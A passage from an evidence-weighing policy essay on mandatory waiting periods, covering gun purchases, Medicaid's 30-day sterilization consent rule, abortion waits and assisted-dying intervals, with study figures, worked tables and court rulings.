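| Gun suicides | Moderate |
| All suicides | Limited |
| Gun homicides | Limited |
| All homicides | Moderate |

RAND's highest rating is "supportive", which it gives to laws that require people to store guns safely away from children. The two suicide ratings are the same as in 2023. Purtle and colleagues say the 2023 ratings were based on just two studies.

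According to The Trace (2020), a news outlet that covers gun violence, RAND would not count a study that compared states at a single point in time and found fewer suicides in those with waiting periods, because those states may differ in other ways. The studies behind a moderate rating are therefore stronger evidence than the same number of ordinary correlations.

The homicide ratings are harder to interpret because RAND rates the evidence on total homicides as stronger than the evidence on gun homicides. A delay on gun purchases should reduce total homicides only by reducing gun homicides, so one would expect the reverse. The difference may reflect which studies met RAND's standard for each outcome.

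The fifth edition covers research published through 2024, so it leaves out the published version of Arnold and Priestley's study and both of the larger estimates from 2026. The first would add support for an effect on suicide. The paper by Hadah and colleagues should add much less, given its problems.

### What does the wait cost buyers?

Hadah and colleagues describe the burden on lawful buyers as minimal. That is probably right for most purchases, since a hunter who plans ahead loses little by collecting a rifle on Thursday instead of Monday. But the delay burdens every buyer to some degree, and very few of them would have died without it.

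Suppose a state has five million residents who make 250,000 gun purchases a year from dealers, and its gun suicide rate is 7.6 per 100,000, the average in the counties that adopted waits. The last column shows how much the delay could cost the average buyer before the costs outweighed the benefits. It values each prevented death at $13.7 million, a US government figure that Hadah and colleagues use.

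| Fall in gun suicides | Deaths prevented a year | Purchases delayed for each death prevented | Highest worthwhile cost per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | 33,000 | $420 |
| 5% | 19 | 13,000 | $1,050 |
| 12% | 46 | 5,500 | $2,500 |

Few people would pay $420 to get a gun three days sooner, so the wait looks worthwhile even on the lowest estimate, provided that not too many people switch to other methods. The calculation also assumes that small burdens on thousands of people can be added up and weighed against a life, which someone who regards buying a gun as a constitutional right may reject.

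The average also doesn't show how much a wait could harm the buyers most at risk. A woman whose former partner has threatened to kill her may want a gun immediately. Suppose that one buyer in a thousand is in immediate danger, which is 250 people a year in this example. The wait would have to increase each one's risk of being killed by nearly 8 percentage points to cancel out the 19 deaths prevented. That seems unlikely for a delay of a few days, but a much smaller increase would still be a serious harm to these buyers, imposed for the benefit of other people.

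Whether a gun would make a threatened woman safer is disputed, as the argument over Maine's law showed. In California, a woman's risk of suicide rose by about half when someone she lived with became a handgun owner, according to Purtle and colleagues. This does not establish what happens when a threatened woman arms herself. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) notes that there is little research on defensive gun use, partly because nobody collects reliable data on it.

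Exemptions can reduce these burdens. The strongest case is for exempting people who probably own a gun already, as Florida does. A dealer can check a concealed-weapon licence or a trade-in on the spot. Hadah and colleagues suggest that even an owner may want a particular new gun in a crisis, but they offer this to explain their result for white people, and that result is doubtful.

An exemption for people under threat is harder to design. If the buyer's word is enough, anyone can claim the exemption, including someone who is suicidal or intends to hurt a partner. If the buyer needs a court order or a police report, getting one may take as long as the waiting period.

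### What have the courts decided?

These estimates play a limited part in court. Since the Supreme Court decided *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* in 2022, a government that restricts conduct protected by the Second Amendment must show that its law fits the country's historical tradition of gun regulation, and evidence that the law saves lives is not enough. Legal arguments over waiting periods have therefore focused largely on whether the right to keep and bear arms covers getting a gun without delay, and on whether older laws resemble a modern waiting period.

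In August 2025, the Tenth Circuit ruled against New Mexico's seven-day wait, while the First Circuit has ruled for Maine's 72-hour wait. Both rulings were preliminary judgments about who would probably win. The difference in length doesn't easily explain the split, because an objection to making a lawful buyer wait after she has passed the background check applies to three days as well as seven.

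The Supreme Court declined to hear the Maine case without endorsing the lower court's ruling, so the disagreement remains and the law differs across the country.

The rulings could eventually improve the evidence, because the timing of a court's decision to strike down a waiting period depends more on the litigation than on suicide trends in the state. The effects of a legislative repeal are harder to isolate, since legislators often change other gun laws too and may be responding to local trends in crime. Researchers could compare states that lose their waiting periods through the courts with states that keep them, and check whether gun suicides rise while other suicides do not.

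## What has the 30-day wait for sterilization done?

The 30-day wait has kept many women on Medicaid from a sterilization they wanted, whereas someone who has to wait three days for a rifle still gets it. Women often want the operation just after they give birth, while they are already in hospital. If the 30 days have not passed by then, they may never get it. The wait is meant to reduce regret and coercion, but nobody appears to have shown that it does.

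### Why the rule exists

Sterilization became much more common in the United States during the 1960s and 1970s, as contraception became legal nationwide, surgery became safer, and new federal programmes began to subsidize family planning for poor women. *Medicaid Policy on Sterilization* (Borrero, Zite and colleagues, 2014) describes many reports from those years of doctors sterilizing poor and minority women who had been pressured into it or had not consented. Critics accused the government of racism and classism in its family planning programmes. Much of the forced sterilization of low-income women took place in the South, according to *When Safeguards Hinder Access*.

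The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare responded with a standard consent form and a 72-hour wait, which it later lengthened to 30 days. Borrero and colleagues date these steps to 1976 and 1978. The Code of Federal Regulations confirms the 1978 date, since it records that the present rules appeared in the Federal Register on 8 November of that year. The 1976 date is less certain, because *Obstetricians Call for Shortening ‘Discriminatory’ Postpartum Sterilization Waiting Period*, in The Well News, puts the 72-hour wait in 1970.

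### What the rule requires

The Medicaid rule withholds federal money from sterilizations that don't meet its conditions. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the patient must be at least 21 when she consents. No court may have declared her mentally incompetent, and she may not be confined in a prison or a mental hospital, even if she entered the hospital voluntarily. The rule also covers men, but they don't have to fit the wait around a delivery date.

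Nobody may take consent from a patient who is in labour, seeking or having an abortion, or under the influence of alcohol or drugs. Whoever takes consent must describe temporary methods of birth control and tell her that the operation is considered irreversible. She can have a witness of her choice present and can withdraw at any time before the operation. She, the person who took her consent and any interpreter must sign the form. The surgeon must also certify that, shortly before operating, he told her again that she would lose no federal benefits by refusing.

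The wait has two exceptions, for premature delivery and emergency abdominal surgery. In both cases, at least 72 hours must have passed since the patient consented. For a premature delivery, she must also have consented at least 30 days before her due date.

Suppose a woman is due on 1 June. To be sterilized that day, she must sign the consent form between 3 December and 2 May, roughly weeks 14 to 36 of her pregnancy. The table shows how the rule applies to different signing dates.

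| She signs | She gives birth | Days between | Will federal money pay for sterilization that day? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | 1 June | 42 | Yes |
| 20 April | 4 May, four weeks early | 14 | Yes, because the birth is premature |
| 28 April | 24 May, eight days early | 26 | No |
| 18 May | 1 June | 14 | No |
| 20 November | 1 June | 193 | No, because her consent has expired |

A fourteen-day wait is enough for the woman whose baby comes four weeks early, but not for the woman who signs on 18 May. The exception helps only people who planned ahead. The woman who signs on 28 April did plan ahead, but she doesn't qualify because a birth eight days early is not ordinarily called premature. The rule doesn't define "premature", so doctors have to decide borderline cases.

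### When the form is late or missing

*Postpartum Patient Perspectives on the US Medicaid Waiting Period for Permanent Contraception*, by Hartheimer, Bullington and colleagues, describes a 33-year-old patient who went into labour about two weeks after signing the consent form. She said her doctor had refused to do the operation at the hospital because Medicaid would not pay. She learned about the wait only after the baby was born. When the researchers interviewed her six to eight weeks after the birth, she still wanted to be sterilized.

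She would have faced no federal wait with private insurance, but states can impose their own. Hartheimer and colleagues note that California requires one for privately insured patients.

A woman who signs in time can also be denied the operation if her clinic hasn't sent the form to the delivery ward, because the hospital needs a signed copy or some way to verify it when the surgeon operates. Russell, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Medicaid Sterilization Consent Forms*, surveyed how states reject forms and found that most respondents cited objective faults such as wrong dates, while many also cited subjective ones such as an illegible signature. Under federal policy, a rejected form should not affect the global fee, a single payment for the whole delivery, but 12% of respondents reported that providers lost it. A hospital that fears losing the fee has good reason to refuse an operation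 over a doubtful form.

A patient who is not sterilized at delivery can try again later, but it is harder. The Well News reports that the later operation happens at least six weeks after the birth and requires additional anaesthesia, often general. The patient also has to find childcare for her new baby, and Medicaid cover for pregnancy has traditionally ended soon after delivery, although many states have extended it. At the hospital studied in *Accessibility to postpartum tubal ligation after a vaginal delivery*, a quarter of the women missed their follow-up appointment.

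Her consent can also expire before she has the operation. Suppose she signed 20 weeks into her pregnancy and gave birth on her due date, but no operating room was free. Her consent expires 40 days after the birth, but the earliest she can have the operation later is at 42 days. She must sign a new form and wait another 30 days, unless someone reminded her to sign one soon after the birth.

### Does the wait prevent regret?

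Many women regret sterilization. The best-known American evidence comes from the Collaborative Review of Sterilization (CREST), which followed more than 10,000 women for up to 14 years, according to *Time to change Medicaid sterilization wait period* (2015). *Robot-Assisted Tubal Reanastomosis after Sterilization* reports that in a 14-year prospective study, evidently CREST, 20.3% of women sterilized at age 30 or younger came to regret it, compared with 5.9% of those sterilized when older. The difference by age is large, though the participants were not a representative sample.

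These figures show that regret is common enough to take seriously, but not that another month of waiting would have prevented it. Women who had few children when they were sterilized regretted it more often, as did women who wanted children with a new partner. A woman sterilized at 25 could not have used a 30-day wait to foresee that she would meet a new partner at 33. An age limit or better counselling about how often young women change their minds would address this kind of regret more directly.

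*Women's Decision-Making for Postpartum Sterilization* (Foley, 2018) reports interviews with 25 women who had been sterilized after giving birth, 15 with Medicaid and ten with private insurance. Most had come to the decision over the course of their reproductive lives. They thought the consent form might help other women but said it had not affected, or would not have affected, their own decision. However, a delay changes the outcome for women who drop out, and the study included only women who had the operation.

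Hartheimer and colleagues interviewed 81 patients at four hospitals, 56 of whom were subject to a wait, either through Medicaid or because they lived in California. All were recorded as wanting sterilization when they left hospital after giving birth, though some later said they had changed their minds.

| Opinion of the wait | Patients | Changed their minds | Still wanted the operation but had not had it |
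|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Neutral or mixed | 23 | 6 | 5 |
| Negative | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Did not know about it | 8 | 0 | 2 |

The paper says 15 people changed their minds, but its groups add up to 14. Either way, that is about a quarter, and most of them approved of the wait. This is the best evidence that the wait helps anyone. One patient who had the operation said she had decided against it during earlier waits.

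This is still weak evidence. The researchers chose participants partly by whether they had received the operation, so the figure of a quarter is not an estimate for Medicaid patients in general. People who changed their minds may have approved of the wait because it happened to suit them. Some would probably have changed their minds without it, since pregnancy lasts for months and a patient can refuse until the surgery begins. The interviews also took place within two months of the birth, which is too early to tell which women will be glad of their decision.

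Not everyone valued the extra time. A 28-year-old who wanted the operation said that she wavered from one minute to the next during the 30 days and would rather have signed right before the delivery. She still wanted the operation in the end but hadn't been sterilized. Her doubts may have shown that she needed the time, or the wait may have caused them by making her revisit a decision she had already made.

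The 30-day wait is also of little use to a woman who misunderstands the operation. Borrero and colleagues cite a study in which 34% of women answered a question about the permanence of sterilization incorrectly after reading the consent form. In a randomized trial with 200 Medicaid patients, a version of the form in simpler language raised the share who knew that the operation was permanent by 16 percentage points, the share who knew about the 30-day wait by 24 points, and the share who knew that temporary methods could be as effective by 8 points. The trial measured these gains in knowledge directly, and there is no comparable result for the wait.

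Poor information and regret do occur together elsewhere. Boufettal, Mahdaoui and Samouh (2014), in *Facteurs déterminants le regret après ligature tubaire*, studied 52 women sterilized in Morocco, 25 of whom regretted it. Doctors had spent very little time explaining the operation to any of the women, and three-quarters of them did not know its possible complications. But only two women regretted it because they had since learned of other contraceptives, and 12 gave religious reasons. The study had no group that received a longer explanation or more time, so it can't show whether either would have reduced regret.

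No study appears to have compared later regret among women who had to wait with regret among similar women who did not. The wait must prevent some regret simply by stopping some operations. If CREST's rates apply, stopping 1,000 sterilizations has the same effect as refusing 1,000 patients at random. It spares 59 to 203 women later regret, depending on their ages, but denies the operation to the other 797 to 941, who would not have regretted it.

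The wait is better than stopping women at random only if the women it stops are more likely than others to regret the operation. That is plausible for women who change their minds during the month, but much less so for those who miss the operation because the baby came eight days early or a clinic lost a form.

### How many requests go unfulfilled?

*Medicaid and Fulfillment of Postpartum Permanent Contraception Requests* (Arora, Chua and colleagues, 2023) provides the best recent comparison by type of insurance. Of 43,915 women studied who gave birth at four sites in four states in 2018 and 2019 (Healio, 2023), 3,013 had Medicaid or private insurance and wanted sterilization. Among these, 52.8% of the Medicaid patients and 70.8% of the privately insured had the operation before leaving hospital.

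Part of this gap reflects other differences between the two groups. The odds of getting the operation were about 2.2 times as high with private insurance, but only 1.48 times as high once the researchers adjusted for age, previous births, type of delivery, prenatal care and several other factors. But adjusting for prenatal care may hide some of the harm done by the wait, because a woman who first sees a doctor late in pregnancy is also likely to sign the form late.

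A year after the birth, the adjusted odds of having been sterilized were still 1.36 times as high for privately insured patients as for those on Medicaid. If the wait had only postponed operations, this gap should have closed as women came back for them. Many women on Medicaid who missed the operation at delivery still had not had it.

### How much of this is due to the wait?

Privately insured patients also go without sterilizations they wanted, for reasons unrelated to the federal consent form. Operating rooms are busy, some hospitals have religious objections, and doctors sometimes judge the surgery too risky or talk a patient out of it. Bullington and Arora (2022), in *Fulfillment of Desired Postpartum Permanent Contraception*, point out that racial differences persist among patients with the same type of insurance, so the Medicaid rule cannot explain all of them.

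Of the 980 Medicaid patients in the 2018–2019 data who did not get the operation, 42.2% had a valid consent form when they gave birth, so something other than the consent rule stopped them. The remaining 566 or so had no valid form. They make up 27% of all Medicaid requests, which is roughly the most the consent rule could have blocked at these hospitals. The true figure is probably lower, because some of these women had changed their minds and others would have had no operating room available anyway.

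A second calculation suggests that the form matters a great deal. If every Medicaid patient who had the operation had a valid form, then about 73% of Medicaid patients with a valid form had the operation, slightly more than the 70.8% of private patients. But women who sign in time may also be more determined or better informed than those who don't, in which case the calculation overstates the form's effect.

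A shortage of operating rooms is unlikely to explain why a woman isn't sterilized during a caesarean, since she is already in an operating room. *Insurance status a barrier to desired sterilization* (Schwartz, 2019) describes a study of a hospital where 2,205 women had caesareans between 2012 and 2014. Medicaid patients who wanted to be sterilized during the surgery were less likely to get it than privately insured patients, and missing forms were the most common reason.

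Other studies also found that consent problems were a common reason sterilization requests went unfulfilled. The Well News reports that 56% of requests went unfulfilled in one group of publicly insured patients, with consent requirements cited in more than two-thirds of those cases, or at least 37% of all requests. By contrast, *Accessibility to postpartum tubal ligation after a vaginal delivery* studied a hospital where the operation did not depend on Medicaid payment and staff had organized to provide it promptly. Of the women there who did not have the operation, 98% went without it at their own request.

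None of these studies separates the effect of the wait from the effect of the paperwork around it. A missing form could mean that the patient decided too late, that her doctor never mentioned the form or that the clinic lost it. The cleanest way to separate the two effects is to remove the wait, as West Virginia did in July 2020 when it began using state money to pay for sterilizations done too early to qualify for federal funding.

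*Medicaid policy change and the association between insurance and postpartum permanent contraception* (Dotson, Pleasants and colleagues, 2025) compared 423 patients who wanted sterilization at the state's university hospital in 2019 and 2021.

| Had the operation before leaving hospital | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicaid patients | 55.0% | 54.9% |
| Patients with other insurance | 73.3% | 68.3% |

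The gap narrowed only because fewer patients with other insurance got the operation, while the Medicaid figure held steady. If the wait had been the main obstacle, the Medicaid figure should have risen. Perhaps doctors and patients had not yet learned of the change, or the hospital still lacked operating rooms. The pandemic may also have reduced operations for everyone in 2021, in which case the Medicaid figure would have risen without it.

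The study is too small to settle this. Medicaid patients gained about five percentage points relative to the others, but the reported margins of error imply a range from roughly 14 points worse to 24 points better. That range includes no effect and an effect large enough to close the whole gap. The study does count against the simplest claim made for repeal, that ending the wait would by itself get most of these women their operations.

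### Pregnancies after an unfulfilled request

In a follow-up of women who asked to be sterilized after giving birth and were not, 47% were pregnant again within a year, according to Borrero and colleagues. *When Safeguards Hinder Access* reports a figure of 22% among women who had never asked for the operation.

Other studies found much lower pregnancy rates. *When Safeguards Hinder Access* cites one in which 24% of Medicaid patients who did not get the operation became pregnant within a year, compared with 9% of privately insured patients. *Outcomes for Women Denied Postpartum Tubal Ligation During the Initial COVID-19 Surge* cites a study of high-risk patients in which 17% became pregnant over 27 months. The rates may depend on which other contraceptives the women could get and how easily they could return for the operation. So a rate of 47% is possible at one hospital but a poor estimate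 for the whole country.

The best-known estimate of the rule's cost depends on this. *Potential unintended pregnancies averted and cost savings associated with a revised Medicaid sterilization policy* (Borrero, Zite and colleagues, 2013) models what happens to requests for publicly funded sterilization after birth. According to the 2014 article's summary of the results, patients obtain the operation in 53% of about 255,000 requests a year. Barriers in Medicaid policy stop another 24%, or 62,000, and other obstacles stop the remaining 23%. In the model, those 62,000 women have 10,000 abortions and 19,000 unintended births in the following year, at a public cost of $215 million.

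The model's 29,000 pregnancies are 47% of 62,000. The table shows how the total changes with the other two rates, and how the public cost changes if every pregnancy costs the same.

| Share who become pregnant | Pregnancies among 62,000 women | Public cost |
|---|---|---|
| 47% in a year | 29,000 | $215 million |
| 24% in a year | 15,000 | $110 million |
| 17% in 27 months | 10,500 | $78 million |

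Even the lowest figure represents a serious burden on women who had asked for a permanent way to avoid pregnancy. But the published total is an estimate of harm from every barrier in the Medicaid policy, including lost forms, not just the 30-day wait. It also assumes that all these women would have had the operation if the policy had not stopped them. In West Virginia, at least, ending the wait did not increase the number of operations by nearly that much.

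### How doctors get round the rule

Some doctors don't follow the rule strictly. In interviews with thirty American obstetrician-gynaecologists, most said they did not sterilize Medicaid patients without a valid form. Others said they sometimes did, because they felt an ethical obligation to the patient or were senior enough to go ahead. Some read the emergency exception broadly, and some backdated the form. Doctors who never made exceptions tended to work at large institutions and worried about losing funding.

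A doctor who backdates the consent form helps a patient who has wanted the operation for years. But the date is the only proof that a patient had a month to think, and a false date would hide that she had been rushed. Backdating also makes a woman's chance of getting the operation depend on which doctor is on duty.

Brazil has had a similar experience with its family planning law, which places strict conditions on sterilization during a caesarean. Doctors often used a diagnosis of HIV to justify the operation, according to *Access to sexual and reproductive health services for women living with HIV*. A 2005 study there found that women with HIV were 82% more likely to be sterilized than other women. Another study ten years later found no significant difference in the risk of sterilization just after birth, but women with HIV were still more likely to be sterilized during a caesarean. Many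 women in both groups wanted to be sterilized and could not be. The exception gave women with HIV better access to an operation that others also wanted, but treating HIV as a reason for sterilization creates a clear risk that women will be pressured into it.

### Should the wait be kept?

Coercion continued after the 1970s. Borrero and colleagues cite allegations that nearly 150 women in California prisons were coercively sterilized between 2006 and 2010. *Implicit Bias in Counseling for Permanent Contraception* counts more than 100 such cases between 1997 and 2010, and describes a Tennessee judge who in 2017 offered prisoners shorter sentences if they accepted sterilization or long-acting contraception. Outside prisons, *Pressure and Pain* reports that pressure to use birth control or be sterilized was a recurring theme in interviews with ten unhoused women.

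*Implicit Bias in Counseling for Permanent Contraception* concludes that the consent process obstructs the people it was meant to protect, but that simply abolishing it would be a mistake. The Latina Institute, an advocacy group, has called the federal consent policy "a much-needed protection", especially for women of colour.

These cases are good evidence that poor and confined women still need protection, but weaker evidence for a 30-day wait. Federal Medicaid money could not lawfully pay for sterilizing a prisoner however long she waited, so the California cases show a failure to protect people whom the federal rule excludes altogether. Waiting a month also doesn't make the offer of a shorter sentence less tempting. A wait helps when the pressure is brief, such as when a doctor raises sterilization during labour, but the rule already forbids taking consent then.

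The strongest argument for the wait is that it can protect patients from pressure at an ordinary appointment. A patient who agrees because her doctor seems to expect it can go home, talk to someone else and decide not to return. One of the patients Hartheimer and colleagues interviewed thought the time could also protect someone whose relative had forced her to sign. That may be right if she can get away from the relative, but otherwise she spends the month with the person pressuring her.

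Opponents of the wait object mainly to whom it covers. *Time to change Medicaid sterilization wait period* reports the argument that it is unjust to make poor women wait for an operation that women with private insurance can have at once. Members of the Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine, which represents specialists in high-risk pregnancy, have called for an end to the requirement on similar grounds, according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *Pregnancy experts call for Medicaid policy change*. Repeal would end this unequal treatment, but a state could also end it by making everyone wait, as California does. That would be an improvement only if the wait does more good than harm to the people who already face it, and the evidence above gives little reason to think it does.

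Borrero and colleagues want to shorten the wait considerably or abolish it, and to replace the form with a tested decision aid that helps patients understand the choice. The Coalition to Expand Contraceptive Access (2023) is more cautious in *Updated recommendations for updating the federal sterilization consent policy and process*. After meetings with 19 experts and discussions with 16 community members, it advised the federal Office of Population Affairs to cut the wait to 72 hours, which it thinks would reduce the burden and keep a safeguard against coercion. It also recommends lowering the minimum age for consenting to sterilization to 18, letting patients consent while seeking an abortion, and allowing people with intellectual disabilities to have help making the decision.

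A 72-hour wait would have helped the 33-year-old who signed two weeks before she went into labour, and the woman in the earlier example whose baby came eight days early. It would do much less for someone who arrives at the hospital with no signed form, because if she goes home two days after the birth, even a form signed on arrival comes too late. The shorter wait would therefore do little about lost forms unless hospitals could verify consent electronically.

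Lowering the age limit, however, is likely to increase regret, since younger women regret sterilization more often. The Coalition to Expand Contraceptive Access defends the change on grounds of autonomy and consistency with other medical care, and asks for counselling resources suited to young people. A government could still shorten the wait without lowering the age limit.

The people the coalition consulted also warned that changing only the form and the wait might achieve little, or even increase coercion, if clinics did not take informed consent seriously. The coalition therefore wants the government to collect data on coercion, ask patients about their experiences and track regret after any reform. It also proposes a system to identify and discipline providers who violate patients' rights, which would act on coercion directly instead of relying on the patient to resist it, as a wait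 does.

The federal rule has not changed so far. The eCFR's *Informed consent*, current to 8 June 2026, still requires staff to tell patients that the operation will not take place for at least 30 days. West Virginia's exception also remains in force. The West Virginia Legislature's *West Virginia Code §9-5-12*, in a copy dated July 2026, directs the state to pay for tubal ligation without the 30-day wait. The West Virginia Bureau for Medical Services has updated its billing rules to separate operations that met the federal waiting requirement from those that did not, so that it can claim federal money for the first group. The state must pay for the rest itself.

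## When does the wait itself do harm?

The 30-day rule prevents women from getting a sterilization mainly when they give birth before the 30 days are over. Abortion and assisted dying have similar deadlines, because a pregnancy advances during the wait and a dying patient may become too ill to ask again. Divorce has no such deadline, but someone in a violent marriage may be in danger until the wait ends.

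Judges have sometimes assumed that a short delay does little harm. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the US Supreme Court upheld Pennsylvania's 24-hour wait for abortion and called it "surely a small cost to impose". The economist Caitlin Myers points out in *Cooling off or Burdened?* (2021) that the Court had little evidence either way, because judges had struck down earlier waits before anyone could study them for long.

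### One trip or two

By 2020, 26 American states enforced a waiting period for abortion, most often of 24 hours. Half of them let a woman receive the required information remotely, but the other half made her receive it in person, which meant a second trip to the clinic.

Myers compared states that introduced each kind of wait with states that did not, using a difference-in-differences design. She used official counts of abortions from 1992 to 2018 and birth certificates for about the same years. She adjusted for poverty, unemployment and several other state policies.

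| | Wait with one trip | Wait with two trips |
|---|---|---|
| Share of abortions in the second trimester | 3.2% higher in the first full year | 19.1% higher |
| Abortion rate among residents | No substantial lasting change | 8.9% lower |
| Birth rate | 0.5% higher | 1.5% higher |

The 19.1% increase is in the share of abortions that take place at 13 weeks or later. The total fell at the same time, so the number of later abortions rose by less. Suppose a state had 1,000 abortions a year before it required two trips, and 116 of them were in the second trimester, which is the average share in Myers's data. A 10.2% fall in abortions within the state would leave about 898, of which about 124 would be in the second trimester. The state would have about 8 more second-trimester abortions, a rise of 7%, and 102 fewer abortions in total.

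Myers calculates that births would have risen by about 1.9% if every missing abortion among residents had led to a birth. They rose by 1.5%, so roughly three-quarters of the missing abortions led to births. Births rose by 1.1% among white women, 2.7% among Black women and 4.4% among Hispanic women.

If women were using the time to change their minds, the number of trips should not matter much. Myers also found that births rose most in counties far from a clinic and in those with high poverty or unemployment. She concludes that the two-trip rule prevents abortions mainly by making them harder to get.

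Counselling in person might also persuade more women than counselling by telephone. That could explain part of the difference between the two kinds of law, but it doesn't easily explain why distance and poverty matter. A more serious concern is that states may have passed other restrictions in the same years. Myers doesn't list clinic regulations among her controls, so clinic closures could account for some of the effect. However, she found no sign that abortion or birth rates were already diverging before the waits began.

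Studies of single states found effects in the same direction. In 2015, Tennessee introduced a 48-hour wait that required two visits. Lindo and Pineda-Torres, whose work Myers describes, found that it raised the second-trimester share of abortions by 62%. Their estimates also suggest that fewer women had abortions, but are too imprecise to rule out no change. They estimated the added cost of a one-day delay under the rule at $282. Three studies of Mississippi's 24-hour rule, which took effect in 1992, found that the second-trimester share rose by 17% to 26% and the abortion rate fell by 10% to 19%.

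It isn't clear whether Tennessee's figure is so high because the wait was longer. Nearly all the other states with waits longer than 24 hours had extended an existing wait, and most did so late in the period Myers studied. She therefore could not easily separate the effect of a longer wait from the effect of the second trip.

A judge blocked Tennessee's rule in October 2020 after finding "overwhelming evidence" that it severely burdened most women seeking an abortion, according to *Tennessee's Mandatory Waiting Period for Abortion* by the Center for Reproductive Rights, which represented the clinics' side. The rule was back in force by April 2021. Tennessee has banned most abortions since the Supreme Court ended the federal right to abortion in 2022, so these results describe the effects of a wait when abortion was otherwise legal.

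The wait can also last much longer than the law requires. *Spatial dimensions of telemedicine and abortion access* describes a rape survivor in Utah for whom a shortage of appointments would have turned a 72-hour wait into a couple of weeks. She found a clinic in Nevada that could see her within 48 hours. *Complex situations* describes a woman who had saved enough for a first-trimester abortion. By the time she could take enough days off work for two visits, she was in the second trimester and could not afford the higher price.

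### Do women change their minds?

Supporters of these laws say a wait gives women time to think. Utah's governor Gary Herbert said in 2012 that it would allow a woman "to fully weigh her options". Utah then became the first state to require a 72-hour wait.

In *Do 72-Hour Waiting Periods and Two-Visit Requirements for Abortion Affect Women's Certainty?*, Roberts, Belusa and Turok (2017) surveyed 500 women at their first visit to four Utah clinics and interviewed 309 of them three weeks later. Of those interviewed, 74% said the extra 72 hours had not changed how certain they were, 17% said it had made them more certain, and 8% less certain. *Utah's 72-Hour Waiting Period for Abortion* reports that, by the time of the interview, 86% of the same women had had an abortion and 8% no longer wanted one.

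WORLD's *Tennessee’s life-saving waiting period* cites the 8% in defence of waiting periods. It also quotes a woman who had worked in a mobile ultrasound unit and thought the wait let women "come down from that crisis". But the Utah study had no comparison group, and some women would have changed their minds without a compulsory wait. ANSIRH, a research group on reproductive health, notes that most of those who changed their minds were already conflicted at the first visit.

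Roberts and colleagues argue against making everyone wait, because changes in certainty were concentrated among the 8% of women who were highly conflicted at the start. The wait made a third of these women less certain, compared with 4% of women who had little conflict. But far more women had little conflict, so only about seven of the 24 women who became less certain had been highly conflicted. Offering extra time only to highly conflicted women would have missed most of the women in whom the wait raised doubts.

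Those doubts seldom changed the outcome. Among women who were not conflicted at the first visit, ANSIRH reports that only 2% did not have an abortion. However, the researchers lost touch with more than a third of the participants, and women who continued their pregnancies may have been less willing to stay in contact. The study also could not include women who never reached the first visit.

Lawmakers also hope to protect women from coercion. In *Understanding why women seek abortions in the US*, about 1% of women said other people had influenced them to have an abortion. Women may not report all such pressure, and the study could not measure how strong it was.

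Nearly two-thirds of women who had abortions in Utah said that the state's mandatory waiting period had affected them negatively, according to George Washington University's *New in Women's Health Issues* (2016). *The impact of mandatory waiting periods on abortion-related outcomes*, a review of American studies, found no significant increase in women's certainty about their decision where the law imposes a wait. The World Health Organization recommended against such waits in 2022.

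Ireland requires a three-day wait and at least two visits for an abortion. In *Abortion policy implementation in Ireland*, all but one of the family doctors interviewed wanted to remove the wait or make it optional, although several thought it helped some patients. One called the delay "a good thing" except when a patient was close to 12 weeks pregnant, the usual legal limit. A woman who asks at six weeks is delayed by three days, but one who asks two days before the limit will pass it during the wait and can no longer have an abortion under the ordinary rules.

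### Patients who die during the wait

Oregon's assisted dying law lets terminally ill adults obtain a lethal dose of medication and take it themselves. Tom Jeanne, a state health official, told Irish legislators in his *Opening statement* (2023) that a patient must make two spoken requests 15 days apart and a written request before two witnesses. The process is meant to protect patients from abuse.

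California adopted the same 15-day interval. Compassion & Choices' *Participation in California End of Life Option Act Dips Slightly* cites a study by Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a large health system, in which a third of patients who asked for the medication died before completing the process, including 21% who died during the 15 days. Compassion & Choices campaigns for access to assisted dying, but the study was of Kaiser's own patients.

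The patients were dying anyway, but they lost the chance to choose how and when. Others lost that chance because they were too weak or disoriented to sign a final form that the law required 48 hours before they took the drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Asking Never Hurts*. California's legislators responded by cutting the 15-day wait to 48 hours and dropping the form (California Legislature, 2021).

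If patients died at the rate implied by the Kaiser study, about 3% would die during a 48-hour wait. Others could still die before getting the medication. Kaiser Permanente's *California End of Life Option Act* explains that the whole process usually takes longer than the legal minimum because medical evaluation and the other steps have no set timetable.

Oregon instead kept its 15-day wait but, since 2020, has exempted patients whom doctors expect to die within 15 days of their first request. The median time from first request to death was 24 days in 2025, compared with 39 days between 1998 and 2023, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *2025 Oregon Death with Dignity Act Data Summary* (2026). The exemption presumably explains part of the drop.

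Canada's 2016 assisted-dying law required patients to wait ten days and then consent again immediately before a doctor or nurse gave the injection. In *Experiences of healthcare providers with eligible patients' loss of decision-making capacity*, clinicians said that the wait increased the risk that a patient would lose the capacity to consent. One said that many people asked for an assisted death only when they were already "beyond the end of their rope", and that the clinician then had to persuade them to wait.

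The fear of losing capacity also changed how patients spent their last days. *Health care providers' ethical perspectives on waiver of final consent* reports that patients often refused or cut back medication that might cloud their minds, so their pain was poorly controlled. Some chose to die earlier than they wanted, while they could still consent. In *Navigating medical assistance in dying from Bill C-14 to Bill C-7*, a participant described a woman who had a stroke half an hour before her planned death, and whose family begged her to wake up and say yes.

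These studies are based on interviews, so they don't show how many patients were affected. The need for final consent probably caused more of the harm than the ten days did, since a patient could lose capacity on the last morning even after a shorter wait. But each extra day raised the risk that a patient would lose capacity before giving final consent.

In March 2021, Canada removed the ten-day wait for patients whose natural death is reasonably foreseeable and let them waive final consent in some circumstances. It also opened assisted dying to people who are not close to death, with a 90-day reflection period, according to *Rural healthcare professionals’ participation in Medical Assistance in Dying (MAiD)*.

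In *How can we improve the experiences of patients and families*, some patients and relatives found the ten days useful for settling the patient's estate and thinking about the decision. Without a compulsory wait, they could still have chosen a later date, but the fixed interval may have spared them from having to ask for more time.

### The case for keeping the wait

Opponents of assisted dying see these changes as proof that safeguards don't last. The US Catholic bishops' *Assisted Suicide States Safeguards* criticizes campaigners who sponsored Washington State's original safeguards and then persuaded the state to cut its wait from 15 days to seven. KFF Health News explains that California's safeguards were meant to protect patients from relatives who saw them as a burden or stood to gain from their deaths.

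A wait could also protect patients from passing despair. Loewenstein and colleagues describe cancer patients whose will to live swung widely within a month, which is good evidence that this danger is real. Two requests made 48 hours apart may both fall within the same period of despair, but requests made two weeks apart are less likely to.

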